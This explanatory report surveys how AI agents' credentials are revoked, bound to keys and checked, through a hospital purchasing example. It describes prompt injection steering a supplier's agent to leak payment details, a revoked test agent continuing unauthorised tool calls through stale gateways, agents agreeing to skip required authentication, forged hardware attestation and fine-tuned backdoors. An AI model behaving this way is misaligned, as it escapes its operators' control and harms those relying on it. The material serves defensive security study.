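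The team reproduced the second case on 16 cloud servers with eight gateways and two receivers. The issuer's software sent revocation notices using Shared Signals, which the OpenID whitepaper describes as promising. The team then blocked one receiver from passing the notice to its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 test calls sent to them, out of 225 in total, and each call changed a file or a database. When the notices reached the gateways, no call succeeded. The team ran 30 rounds, then repeated the experiment on a second set of servers and got identical results.

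The failure rate was almost 50% because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so the rate is not an estimate of how often such faults happen in practice. The experiment does show that an issuer's records can look perfect while half the gateways fail to enforce the revocation.

These calls were prepared in advance, so the team also tested an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that use outside tools. The agent ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini and chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. The researchers revoked its access after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When delivery of the revocation was blocked, the agent made 344 further calls across another 20 runs, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The test shows that a live agent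 can do unauthorised work through an out-of-date gateway, but it gives little idea how much a competent agent would do, because this one passed only four of 60 runs.

The same study simulated ways of repairing lost notices across 1,000 gateways. When the team blocked delivery to a fifth of them, sending notices directly and repairing failures let through an average of 0.9 unauthorised calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a public log. But repair required more messages. With half the gateways blocked, it exceeded the message limit the team had set beforehand, although it still let through only 1.7 unauthorised calls per gateway.

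The hospital should therefore require a receipt from every gateway before treating a revocation as complete. It also needs an accurate list of its gateways, because it won't notice that a receipt is missing if the gateway isn't on the list.

### Credentials that need constant renewal

Another approach makes authority end when messages stop arriving, so nobody has to deliver a revocation. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a parent agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat. Each time a sub-agent identifies itself, it must present a recent heartbeat and sign a fresh challenge with its own key. The verifier needs only a clock and the parent's public key, stored beforehand. Once the operator stops the parent, the last heartbeat soon becomes too old for the sub-agent to use.

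Deochake proved a limit on how long a sub-agent can continue:

W ≤ A + h + c

Here A is the maximum age of a heartbeat that a verifier accepts, h is the time between heartbeats, and c is the largest difference between the clocks. If the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, verifiers accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and clocks differ by at most one second, the limit is 41 seconds. This limit holds even if the verifier loses its network connection. In the blocked-receiver experiment, a gateway that required heartbeats would have started refusing calls, provided the hospital had also stopped the parent agent.

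In simulations, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. A simulated verifier whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted a stopped agent's children for 70 seconds.

Deochake also tested real agents running on GPT-4o mini. After the researcher stopped their parent, five workers with ordinary hour-long tokens made 175 more tool calls in the roughly 45 seconds they were observed. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats reduced the total only by imposing a shorter time limit. At that rate, the workers with hour-long tokens could have made about 14,000 calls before the tokens expired.

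The advertised ninetyfold improvement compares a 40-second limit with an hour-long token. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. But a 40-second token normally needs a working connection to its issuer for each renewal. Here the parent supplies the renewal, and the same heartbeat can serve any number of children.

In another test, stopping the top agent in a four-level group of 49 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. However, the verification procedure checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. After the top agent stops, the lowest-level agents are cut off only once every agent in between has stopped sending heartbeats too. An attacker who controlled one of these intermediate agents might keep it sending heartbeats, and so keep its children authorised.

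The scheme fails if an attacker steals a parent's heartbeat key, because the attacker can renew the children's authority indefinitely. To stop this, verifiers have to learn that the key is no longer valid, which requires the kind of network message the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware, but an intruder might still be able to use the key without extracting it, as happened at DigiNotar.

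Heartbeats would not have stopped Monday's glove shipment either. The supplier checked the purchasing agent's authority on Friday, while the agent's heartbeats were still arriving, and the order needed no further check.

### When has all the work ended?

To deal with orders like that one, the hospital has to find everything that still depends on the revoked grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls the goal "root-scoped quiescence", where the root is the original grant. The grant is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new protected action and every relevant action accepted before the cut-off is on record. Work under other grants can continue.

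An agent's work can continue even when the agent appears to have stopped. MCP and A2A, the main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has ended. Closing the agent's program leaves its queued orders in place, and revoking its token may not revoke other tokens it has obtained.

Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown procedure. The hospital first records the revocation in a central ledger, to prevent new delegations under the old grant, and sets the final list of companies and systems that must respond. Each then sets up a "fence", a point in its own records after which it refuses every action that depends on the old grant. In the example, the supplier would check the glove order again before dispatch and reject it. The supplier would also report any actions it accepted before the fence and any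 messages it has sent to other companies.

The hospital has to match messages sent with messages received. Otherwise the supplier might report that it has no outstanding work just after sending a delivery request, while the freight company reports the same just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but the delivery would still go ahead.

The system must decide separately whether shared work can continue. The freight agent can finish a booking it started for purchasing only if the pharmacy's current grant is sufficient for that booking, and the system must record the change of authority. Otherwise, the freight agent could use the pharmacy's authority to justify completing the attacker's orders.

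The procedure ends with one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. If a company fails to respond, the result remains indeterminate, however long the hospital waits. This avoids a verdict without evidence, but it also means that one courier with an old booking system could prevent the hospital from ever getting a clear answer.

Zhu and Wang proved that the procedure never declares a grant quiescent too early, provided that the list includes every system through which the grant could cause a protected action, and that each of those systems enforces its fence and reports accurately. An open network of agents would rarely meet these conditions, but a marketplace could require its members to meet them.

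The test evidence is much more limited. The tests covered 17 cases on one local system, with no outside companies or real agent framework. In both cases that relied on cancellation alone, an action scheduled earlier still took effect after the system acknowledged the cancellation. Recording the revocation without a fence failed in the same way. With both a recorded revocation and a fence, the system rejected the late action in all four relevant cases, including one after a restart and one in which a program held out-of-date records. The paper also reports that other researchers have found work continuing after cancellation and past time limits in existing agent frameworks, so the problem is not confined to this test system.

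Quiescence does not reverse anything. If the supplier had dispatched the gloves on Friday, the hospital would have to return them or pay.

### When the hospital is still bound

The hospital may also have to pay for an order that its agent places after the revocation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), revocation ends the agent's actual authority, which the hospital gave it, but under common law does not by itself end its apparent or "ostensible" authority. Apparent authority is the authority that other people reasonably believe the agent has because of how the hospital has behaved, so the hospital can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation.

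In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man had led a trader to believe that someone could act for him. The man later became insane, which ended that person's actual authority, but the trader did not know this, and the man was still liable for what the trader supplied.

A supplier that has filled the purchasing agent's orders every week for a year could make a similar argument. If the hospital revokes the credential without telling the supplier, and the supplier's software does not check for revocations, the supplier might ship another order and expect payment. The outcome is uncertain because, as Blycha and colleagues also point out, an AI agent is not an agent in law. A court would have to decide how far rules made for human agents apply when software places the order.

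The hospital can reduce the risk with a contract that requires suppliers to check the agent's current authority before accepting each order, and that treats a revocation as notice from the moment it appears in an agreed registry. A supplier that skipped the check would then find it hard to argue that it had reasonably relied on the agent. The contract could also specify who bears losses that arise before suppliers learn of the revocation. Blycha and colleagues recommend terms like these as part of a legal registry for AI agents that they are developing. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would have to settle whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone else.

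## How can someone use a credential issued to another agent?

Even a valid, up-to-date credential from an honest auditor can mislead the hospital if the wrong agent presents it. The supplier's agent sends its audit credential to every customer. Any of those customers, or an intruder in one of their systems, could send the same file to the hospital and pose as the supplier.

### Bearer credentials and key binding

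A bearer credential works for anyone who has a copy of it, like a concert ticket with no name on it. Passwords, API keys and many of the tokens software uses to access online services are bearer credentials. Checking the signature, expiry date and revocation status can't expose a thief, because the stolen copy is identical to the original.

Key binding ties a credential to a key pair. The supplier's agent generates the pair and sends only the public key to the auditor, which includes it in the credential before signing. To use the credential, an agent must prove that it controls the matching private key. A thief who copies the credential doesn't get that private key, and replacing the public key would invalidate the auditor's signature.

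The auditor has to put the right key into the credential. In an unfinished security analysis of the OpenID protocols for verifiable credentials, Fett and Lodderstedt (2024) require issuers to include only a key that belongs to the real holder, and require the protocols to stop outsiders from interfering with this step. DigiCert's initialization codes worked for anyone who had them, which left this step open to the attacker.

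Some checks don't need key binding. Fett and Lodderstedt give the example of a car rental company that wants to know whether every driver named in a contract has a licence. One customer can present all the licences, because the company only needs to know that they exist. The hospital could also let a broker present ten suppliers' audit credentials while it draws up a shortlist. If one of those suppliers' agents then asked for payment details, the hospital would need proof that the agent held the key bound to its credential.

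### How an agent proves that a credential is its own

A sound presentation has five steps:

1. The hospital's software generates a fresh random value, called a nonce, and sends it to the supplier's agent.
2. The supplier's software writes a short message containing the nonce, the hospital's name, the time, a fingerprint of the credential and a fingerprint of the transaction. Here the transaction is an offer of gloves, including the price, the quantity and the supplier's bank account.
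3. It signs this message with the private key that matches the public key in the credential, then sends the message, the signature, the credential and the offer.
4. The hospital's software checks the auditor's signature on the credential, then uses the public key in the credential to check the signature on the message.
5. It confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, that the name is its own, and that the fingerprints match the credential and the offer it received. It then marks the nonce as used.

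Leaving out any of the main elements makes a different attack possible.

If the hospital doesn't ask for the signed message, anyone with a copy of the credential can use it, even though the credential contains a key. The same happens if the software checks a signed message when one arrives but also accepts credentials without one, because a thief will leave it out. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which requests need a signed message. Its software must also check the signature with the public key in the credential, because if it accepted a key sent separately, the thief could sign with their own key.

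Without the nonce, someone who records a presentation can replay it. Because the offer is signed, the attacker can only repeat it unchanged, but the hospital might still order and pay for the gloves twice. The time in the message reduces the risk, since the hospital can reject anything more than a minute old. But a fast attacker can replay a message thousands of times in that minute, unless the hospital keeps a record of the messages it has accepted.

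If the signed message doesn't include the hospital's name, a fraudster can forward the hospital's challenge to the real supplier. The fraudster's agent contacts the hospital, claims to be the supplier and receives a nonce. It also contacts the supplier's agent, posing as a new customer who wants a quote, and presents the hospital's nonce as its own. The supplier's agent signs the nonce and its offer in good faith. The fraudster passes everything on to the hospital, which sees a correct answer and sends its payment details to the fraudster.

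If the signed message has to name the verifier, the supplier's agent will name the fraudster's company and the hospital will reject the message. This works only if the supplier's software checks for itself who it is dealing with, for example by using the other party's website certificate. If it copies whatever name the customer gives, the fraudster can give the hospital's name.

If the signature doesn't cover the transaction, it shows that the supplier's agent took part in the exchange but not what it offered. Companies often route their agents' messages through a gateway. An intruder in the supplier's gateway could replace the bank account in the offer with their own, and the signature would still be valid because it covers only the nonce, the hospital's name, the time and the credential.

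Signing the transaction also helps against some forwarding that naming the verifier doesn't stop. Fett and Lodderstedt warn that an attacker might start a session with a verifier and then get the real holder to complete it. For example, a fraudster could open a session in the hospital's purchasing system and send the supplier's agent a link to it. The agent would be signing for the right hospital but in the fraudster's session. If the signed message has to include the transaction, the supplier's software can refuse to sign an offer it did not make.

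### What the current standards cover

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines SD-JWT, a credential format that lets the holder reveal some claims and hide others. With key binding, the holder signs the nonce, the verifier's identifier, the time and a fingerprint of the credential. Few standards cover all four. The fingerprint includes the claims the holder has chosen to reveal, so a middleman can't hide or add claims on the way.

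The signed message doesn't have to mention the transaction. Developers can add it, but the standard discourages extra fields without a compelling reason, because other companies' software may not be able to process them. Key binding is also optional. Fett and colleagues point out that a dishonest verifier can pass a credential on to any other verifier that doesn't require key binding.

Key binding makes it easier to track a holder, because every verifier sees the same public key. The SD-JWT standard suggests issuing a batch of credentials with the same claims but different keys, so that the holder can use a different credential with each verifier. Preventing tracking would matter more for a private person's shopping agent than for a supplier that wants its customers to recognise it. Batch issuance also gives the issuer more credentials to revoke if something goes wrong.

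Demonstrating proof of possession (DPoP) protects tokens in OAuth, the standard by which a user or company lets one application access its data in another. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that the application creates a new signed proof for every request. The proof covers a fingerprint of the token, the time, a unique number, the web address and the type of request, such as reading or sending data. It doesn't cover the content of the request, where an agent would put its order. The designers left the content out to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it.

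The nonce is optional in DPoP, and leaving it out allows another attack. Someone who controls the application for an hour could sign proofs dated over the following weeks, then use them on another machine without the private key. In the standard's example, a bank employee prepares proofs at work to get around the bank's audit controls later. A nonce from the server prevents this because the attacker can't sign a nonce the server hasn't issued yet. A short-lived token also limits the damage, since each proof works only with the token it was made for.

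A server can block replays by remembering each proof's unique number, but Fett and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address but have no shared record of the numbers already used. An operation limit on a credential is similarly hard to enforce when several verifiers keep separate counts.

TLS is the encryption behind secure websites. Normally only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides present certificates and prove that they control the matching keys. This protects everything they send over the connection, including the content that DPoP leaves out. However, an agent's request often passes through several systems, and Otsuka and colleagues explain that mutual TLS identifies the original sender only to the first one. If the supplier's messages reach the hospital through a marketplace, mutual TLS proves only that the hospital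 is connected to the marketplace. An IETF draft design therefore adds a signed proof to the request itself, so that the proof can travel with it through every system. Otsuka and colleagues report that the draft's security section still consisted of a "TODO" in April 2026.

In A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, address, skills and sign-in requirements. The publisher can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it. This helps a customer who uses the card to contact the agent. But if an unknown agent contacts the hospital and sends the supplier's card, the signature doesn't show that the caller is the supplier, because anyone can download the card. Publishers also write their own cards, so a signature doesn't show that anyone independent has checked the claims.

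| Mechanism | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT with key binding | The credential, the revealed claims, the verifier, the nonce and the time | The transaction, unless developers add it |
| DPoP | The token, the web address, the type of request and the time, plus a nonce if the server demands one | The content of the request |
| Mutual TLS | The two ends of a connection and everything they send over it | Who sent the request, if it came through another system |
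| Signed A2A agent card | The text of the card and the publisher's key | Who is presenting the card, and whether its claims are true |

A hospital could use mutual TLS for the connection and SD-JWT with key binding for the audit credential, and agree with its suppliers on a field for the transaction's fingerprint. It would then depend on the suppliers' software to fill in that field correctly.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

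In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift's maker, Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, where many of those companies keep their customer records, and Drift used the tokens to access each company's data.

According to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*, the security firm Mandiant investigated the breach for Salesloft and found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, between March and June. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

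Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens as if Drift had sent them, so the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce. The tokens worked from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so they were effectively bearer credentials.

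Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August they logged in from a new address, copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the copying job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare used other logs to reconstruct what happened.

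Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August.

The delay mattered because the stolen data contained more credentials. Customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support messages, and the attacker searched the data for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, more than a week after the attacker had copied it. It found no sign of misuse. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these other tokens, which anyone who found them could have used until Cloudflare replaced them.

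Key binding would probably have made the attack harder, but how much harder depends on where Drift stored its private keys. If the keys had been stored with the tokens, the attacker could have taken both. If the keys had been in a hardware security module, the attacker could have obtained signed proofs only while it had access to Drift's systems. In either case, key binding would have helped only if Salesforce had required the proofs.

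Salesloft has since replaced Drift's tokens and other secrets, improved its logging and shortened sessions on its internal systems. Replacing a token makes stolen copies useless, but anyone who obtains the new token can still use it. Cloudflare recommends tying sessions to the party that opened them and restricting the network addresses from which outside software can connect. An address restriction is cruder than key binding but easier to introduce. It could have blocked the logins from rented servers if Drift always connected from known addresses.

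### Agents that share an API key

Many agents don't have their own credential to steal, because they run on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite another publication's estimate that 45.6% of organisations run agents this way, but when they quote it they don't name the organisation behind the survey or describe its sample. The figure therefore suggests that the practice is common but doesn't reliably measure how common.

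If five of the hospital's agents use the same key to book warehouse space, the warehouse can't tell which of them made a booking. An attacker who hijacks one agent can act as any of the five. When the hospital discovers the hijacking, it has to cancel the key for all five, which gives its staff a reason to hesitate.

Giving every agent its own key pair solves this, but the hospital then has many more keys to manage. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities at companies, which found 144 for every human one. That count covers all kinds of software, not just AI agents, but it shows why staff can't manage the keys by hand.

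Another option is a token vault, which keeps the real credentials and gives each agent a reference to them. When an agent needs to book warehouse space, it sends the reference to the vault, which makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that call alone. An attacker who reads the agent's memory doesn't find the real credentials, and the hospital can cut off one agent by cancelling its reference.

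The vault has to check who is sending each reference, or the reference becomes a bearer credential too. The vault also holds many valuable credentials in one place, as Drift's cloud systems did.

### Tying approval to a single payment

The risk of substitution is greatest when an agent can spend money. AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, records a user's authorisation in a signed "mandate". The more a mandate specifies, the better it prevents substitution. If the hospital signs a mandate for "up to $5,000 of gloves this week", a hijacked agent can still buy from a dishonest seller at a bad price. If the mandate fixes the seller, products, price and delivery address, an attacker can't change any of them without invalidating the signature. But somebody then has to approve every order, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

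In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design by their company, ChainIT, for payments by people as well as agents. They point out that the problem is older than AI. For example, two managers might approve a payment file on screen but the bank might receive a different one, or a supplier's account number might change after someone approves the invoice.

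In one design, software calculates a fingerprint of the whole transaction, including the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount, the currency and the period in which it is valid. Any approval applies to that fingerprint. The system then reserves the money from the agent's budget and issues a credential that works once, for that transaction and that recipient. It ties the credential to a key for the agent's current session, so a thief can't use a copy. The system that makes the payment checks the credential against the transaction and uses up the credential in the same step.

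Reserving the money first keeps an agent from exceeding its budget when it makes two payments at once. Without reservations, if $1,000 remains and two requests for $800 arrive together, both might go through because each is checked against the full $1,000. With reservations, the first request sets aside $800, leaving only $200 for the second. Prakash's tokens lack this protection.

The design lets an agent make payments within limits set in advance, so that a person doesn't have to approve every purchase. If the payee is new, the destination has changed or the amount is higher, a person must approve the exact transaction with a biometric check. The limits therefore determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do without anyone noticing. For example, a hijacked agent with permission to pay 20 regular suppliers up to $1,000 each could still place 20 unnecessary orders.

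ChainIT's paper describes the company's own product and illustrates the design with an invented scenario rather than a trial. Matching fingerprints show that somebody approved that exact payment, but not that the person understood it. If an attacker controls the screen, the person might see one payee and approve another. The approval device therefore has to calculate the fingerprint from the same details it displays.

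### When language models run the exchange

All these protections assume that the software follows the protocol. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tested what happens when a language model controls the protocol steps. They built four agents across two organisations. Each agent had its own key pair and credentials. Ordinary programs created and checked signatures, but the model's output determined when to call them and what to send, based on plain-English instructions.

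The team tested three procedures. In two of them, an agent and an issuer from the same organisation had to authenticate each other before the issuer gave the agent a new credential. These two differed only in the software framework used to build the agents. In the third, agents from different organisations authenticated each other over A2A. The team ran each of the first two 100 times per model and the third ten times. The paper mentions five OpenAI models but names only four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and a smaller version of each.

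The agents using GPT-4.1 nearly always completed the third procedure and one of the first two, but they often failed the other, although the instructions were almost the same. Some agents asked again for data they had already received. Others authenticated but then waited indefinitely instead of asking for the credential. In several runs, the model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute while passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched the text.

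These failures were inconvenient but mostly safe. When a model misspells part of a credential, the signature check fails, which gives the other agent a reason to refuse it. In one run, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agents agreed that checking one side was enough to issue a credential, although their instructions required checking both. The skipped check had no signature to verify, so no invalid signature could reveal the problem.

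This happened once in at least 840 runs, but nobody in the experiment was trying to cause it. A fraudster would keep asking agents to skip the check and would try different arguments, so the rate of accidental failures is a poor guide to the success rate of an attack. The completion rates also come from models several generations old using this particular software, and current models may be much more reliable.

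The case reveals a weakness in the design, and a better model would make such failures rarer but not eliminate them. The issuer's signing program should have refused to sign until another program confirmed that both sides had authenticated. Then, even if the agents had agreed to skip authentication, they couldn't have issued the credential.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code pass credentials between the agents and the checking programs, which should prevent the misspellings. The model would still decide when to start an exchange and whether to share a credential, and it would still interpret claims written in ordinary language. The change should also make the exchange much faster, because looking up keys and running the programs took less than 1% of the total time.

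## Does control of the key show that the certified agent is acting?

When the supplier's agent answers the hospital's challenge correctly, the hospital learns only that something with access to the supplier's private key has replied. The auditor tested a particular model with particular instructions and tools, run by a particular company. Even if nobody has stolen the key, any other software that can use it could answer the challenge just as well. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on identity for AI systems, points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

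### The operator swaps the model

Suppose the supplier moves its agent to a cheaper model but keeps the same instructions, tools and key. The credential still proves that the auditor made its claim about the supplier's agent, and the signed challenge shows that someone with the supplier's key is taking part. But the audit is now weak evidence of how the agent will handle payment details.

Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this kind of change by loading the same persona, memory and rules onto three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They did 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated domains. Some swaps changed the agent's decisions significantly and others did not. The shared setup made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. All three models produced statements that they followed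 the policy fully, but their decisions under pressure differed, so the hospital would learn little by asking the agent whether it still obeys its rules.

The supplier may not know about the swap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. It tested 24 connections, each sold as a named model, from three resellers. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official service. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Identity tests like this are probabilistic, so a failure does not prove a swap. The researchers also chose resellers that hide where they get their access, so the results are weak evidence about official providers.

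### Many copies share a key

The supplier might use one key for 200 instances of its agent, each with a different customer's conversation in memory. As with a shared API key, a correct answer to the hospital's challenge doesn't show which instance replied. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware, because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once.

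This matters when copies have different histories, for example because an attacker has corrupted one copy's memory. It hardly matters for a claim that is true of every copy, such as which tools the agent has.

Copying also causes trouble when an agent has authority that only one agent should use. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an operator copying an agent's files to a second server. Both copies then have the same identifier, and each might spend the same $5,000 budget. A lease can prevent this by letting only one copy act at a time. Another remedy is to give every instance its own key and have the supplier sign a statement linking that key to the audited configuration. The hospital then has to trust the supplier to link only instances that match the audit.

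### The agent follows planted instructions

Instructions hidden in a document or web page, a form of prompt injection, might make the supplier's agent send a customer's payment details to an attacker. The attacker doesn't need the key and doesn't have to change the model, the standing instructions or the tools.

In this attack, the certified agent is the one acting. The credential still proves everything it proved before the attack, and a signature on the transaction correctly shows that the agent made the offer, but neither shows whose wishes the agent was carrying out. The hospital therefore also needs limits on what any certified agent can obtain or do.

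### Hashes of the configuration

Including a description of the agent in its credential can narrow the gap. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the model and contains a hash, or fingerprint, of the agent's tools. The hash covers each tool's name, version, permissions and, where available, source code. Whenever the agent requests access, software recalculates the hash and refuses the request if the result differs from the certified hash.

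Zhou tested the design on a group of five agents running on Claude models. It caught an added tool, an altered tool and an agent that was certified with Claude Sonnet 4 but ran Claude Haiku 4.5. It raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a similar check, which also covers a hash of the standing instructions and takes place just before the model runs.

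These checks work well against changes that the agent's own software reports accurately, but a dishonest supplier could program that software to report the approved values whatever it was running. In ATI, the comparison runs inside the same program and produces no signed report, and nobody repeats it when a request passes to another organisation's agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier design for recording a model's hash only as a label, because the operator can swap the model without changing the label.

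When a commercial tool's code is secret, Zhou's certificate can include only a hash of the tool's public description, so the maker could change the code without changing the hash. A supplier that uses a commercial model over the internet can't hash the model's weights either, because it never receives them.

Planted instructions don't change the hash either. Zhou's system keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents send each other, which helped trace such attacks afterwards but did not prevent them.

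### Evidence from the chip

Runtime attestation aims to prevent the supplier from lying about its software by having the computer's processor report what is running. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the chain of trust for AMD's server chips. Applied to the supplier's agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. AMD builds a unique secret into each chip. It also issues a certificate for a signing key derived from that secret and the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software.
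2. The supplier starts the agent's software in an encrypted area of memory that the rest of the machine can't read. A separate security processor on the chip calculates a hash of what it loaded, called a measurement.
3. The agent's software creates its key pair inside this protected memory. It asks the security processor for a report that includes a fingerprint of the public key and the hospital's nonce.
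4. The security processor signs the report with the chip's key.
5. The hospital checks that AMD certified the chip's key, then compares the measurement with the one the auditor recorded.

If everything works, the hospital knows that the agent's key belongs to software that started in the audited state, but not whether the software is good or whether the agent has acquired new tools since. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, the report covers the agent's program but not the model. To cover the model, its provider would have to attest its own machines too, and according to Zhou, most current services lack the hardware for this.

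Attestation can also cover a particular answer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that the chip sign a fingerprint of the agent's result together with the nonce, so that nobody can attach the attestation report to a different result. A third party can't rerun the model and expect the same words, so the signature doesn't show that this was the only answer the model could have given. The paper's experiment used a simulated chip and an artificial result.

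*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a method for suppliers that want to keep their agents secret. A publicly known safety filter surrounds the private agent, and the hardware attests that the filter handled each input and response. This could help against planted instructions, but it proves only that the filter ran, and the filter may have missed the attack.

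### Forging the chip's report

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge these reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a home-made device between the processor and its memory. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The memory is encrypted, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. The team matched encrypted values to the numbers used in a signature calculation and recovered a key that certifies Intel's reports.

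The machine they attacked had Intel's fully trusted status. With the stolen key, they could sign reports for software that had no protection at all, and they could present a report from another computer's NVIDIA chip as their own. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The hospital would have rejected that report if it had compared the measurements with the auditor's, but an attacker could copy the correct measurements into a forged report.

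*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel says its technology is not designed to resist such physical attacks. Intel had taken the same position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected chips with an older type of memory. It told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope.

That position is reasonable if the server is in a guarded data centre and the hospital trusts the company that runs it. It helps little if the supplier keeps the server in its own building, because the hospital wants attestation so that it doesn't have to trust the supplier. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure cloud facility or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. The hospital then depends on the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

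Some attacks don't need physical access. Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the built-in secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this form of attestation. They assumed an attacker with full control of the host machine and its firmware, which a supplier running its own server would have. With the secret, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, so a report that lists the latest security updates can't be trusted if it comes from an affected chip. The hospital could refuse reports from Milan processors.

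### Replaying prompts

Behavioural tests compare what the agent does now with a stored reference, and they don't rely on the supplier's reports or hardware. The simplest version repeats earlier prompts and measures how closely the new answers match the old ones.

This depends on how consistently an unchanged model answers. Zhou sent repeated prompts to nine models from seven companies, with the randomness setting at zero, and scored each pair of answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their characters matched. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.617, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average. The paper describes 100 prompts and ten repetitions per model, which would make 9,000 calls, but it reports 5,400, so the design is unclear.

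A replay test could therefore work well for an agent running on Haiku 4.5 but poorly for one running on Kimi K2.5. The best single threshold Zhou found across the nine models was 0.146. At that threshold, the rates of false alarms and missed swaps add up to about 43% for a single comparison. Three of the four least consistent models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

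In a separate experiment, Zhou tested whether replay could detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Zhou used additional training (fine-tuning) to plant three kinds of backdoor in three small open-weight models, triggered by a keyword, a topic or meaning, or a combination of conditions. The tests used between 10 and 200 prompts, chosen in four ways. The detection rate was at least 90% in all 357 configurations and averaged about 99% with ten prompts.

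That result offers limited reassurance, because the fine-tuning had changed the models' everyday answers so much that almost any comparison would have revealed it. On ordinary prompts, the altered models scored only 0.057 against the originals, below the average for unrelated models in the first experiment. A careful attacker would try to leave everyday answers unchanged, and Zhou accepts that subtler substitutions might escape detection. The experiment also doesn't show how well replay would work on models as inconsistent as Kimi K2.5.

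Zhou gives an upper limit on what a replacement model can hide. If its answers differ noticeably from the original model's on a fraction *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The results below are calculated from this formula.

| Share of prompts where the replacement differs | Chance of passing 50 tests | Chance of passing 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
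| 2% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

If an agent passes 50 tests, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would differ on no more than about 9% of similar prompts, which is still a lot for a hospital worried about payment details. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real requests. If a backdoor responds only to one hospital's name and the auditor never uses it, the agent will pass no matter how many tests the auditor runs.

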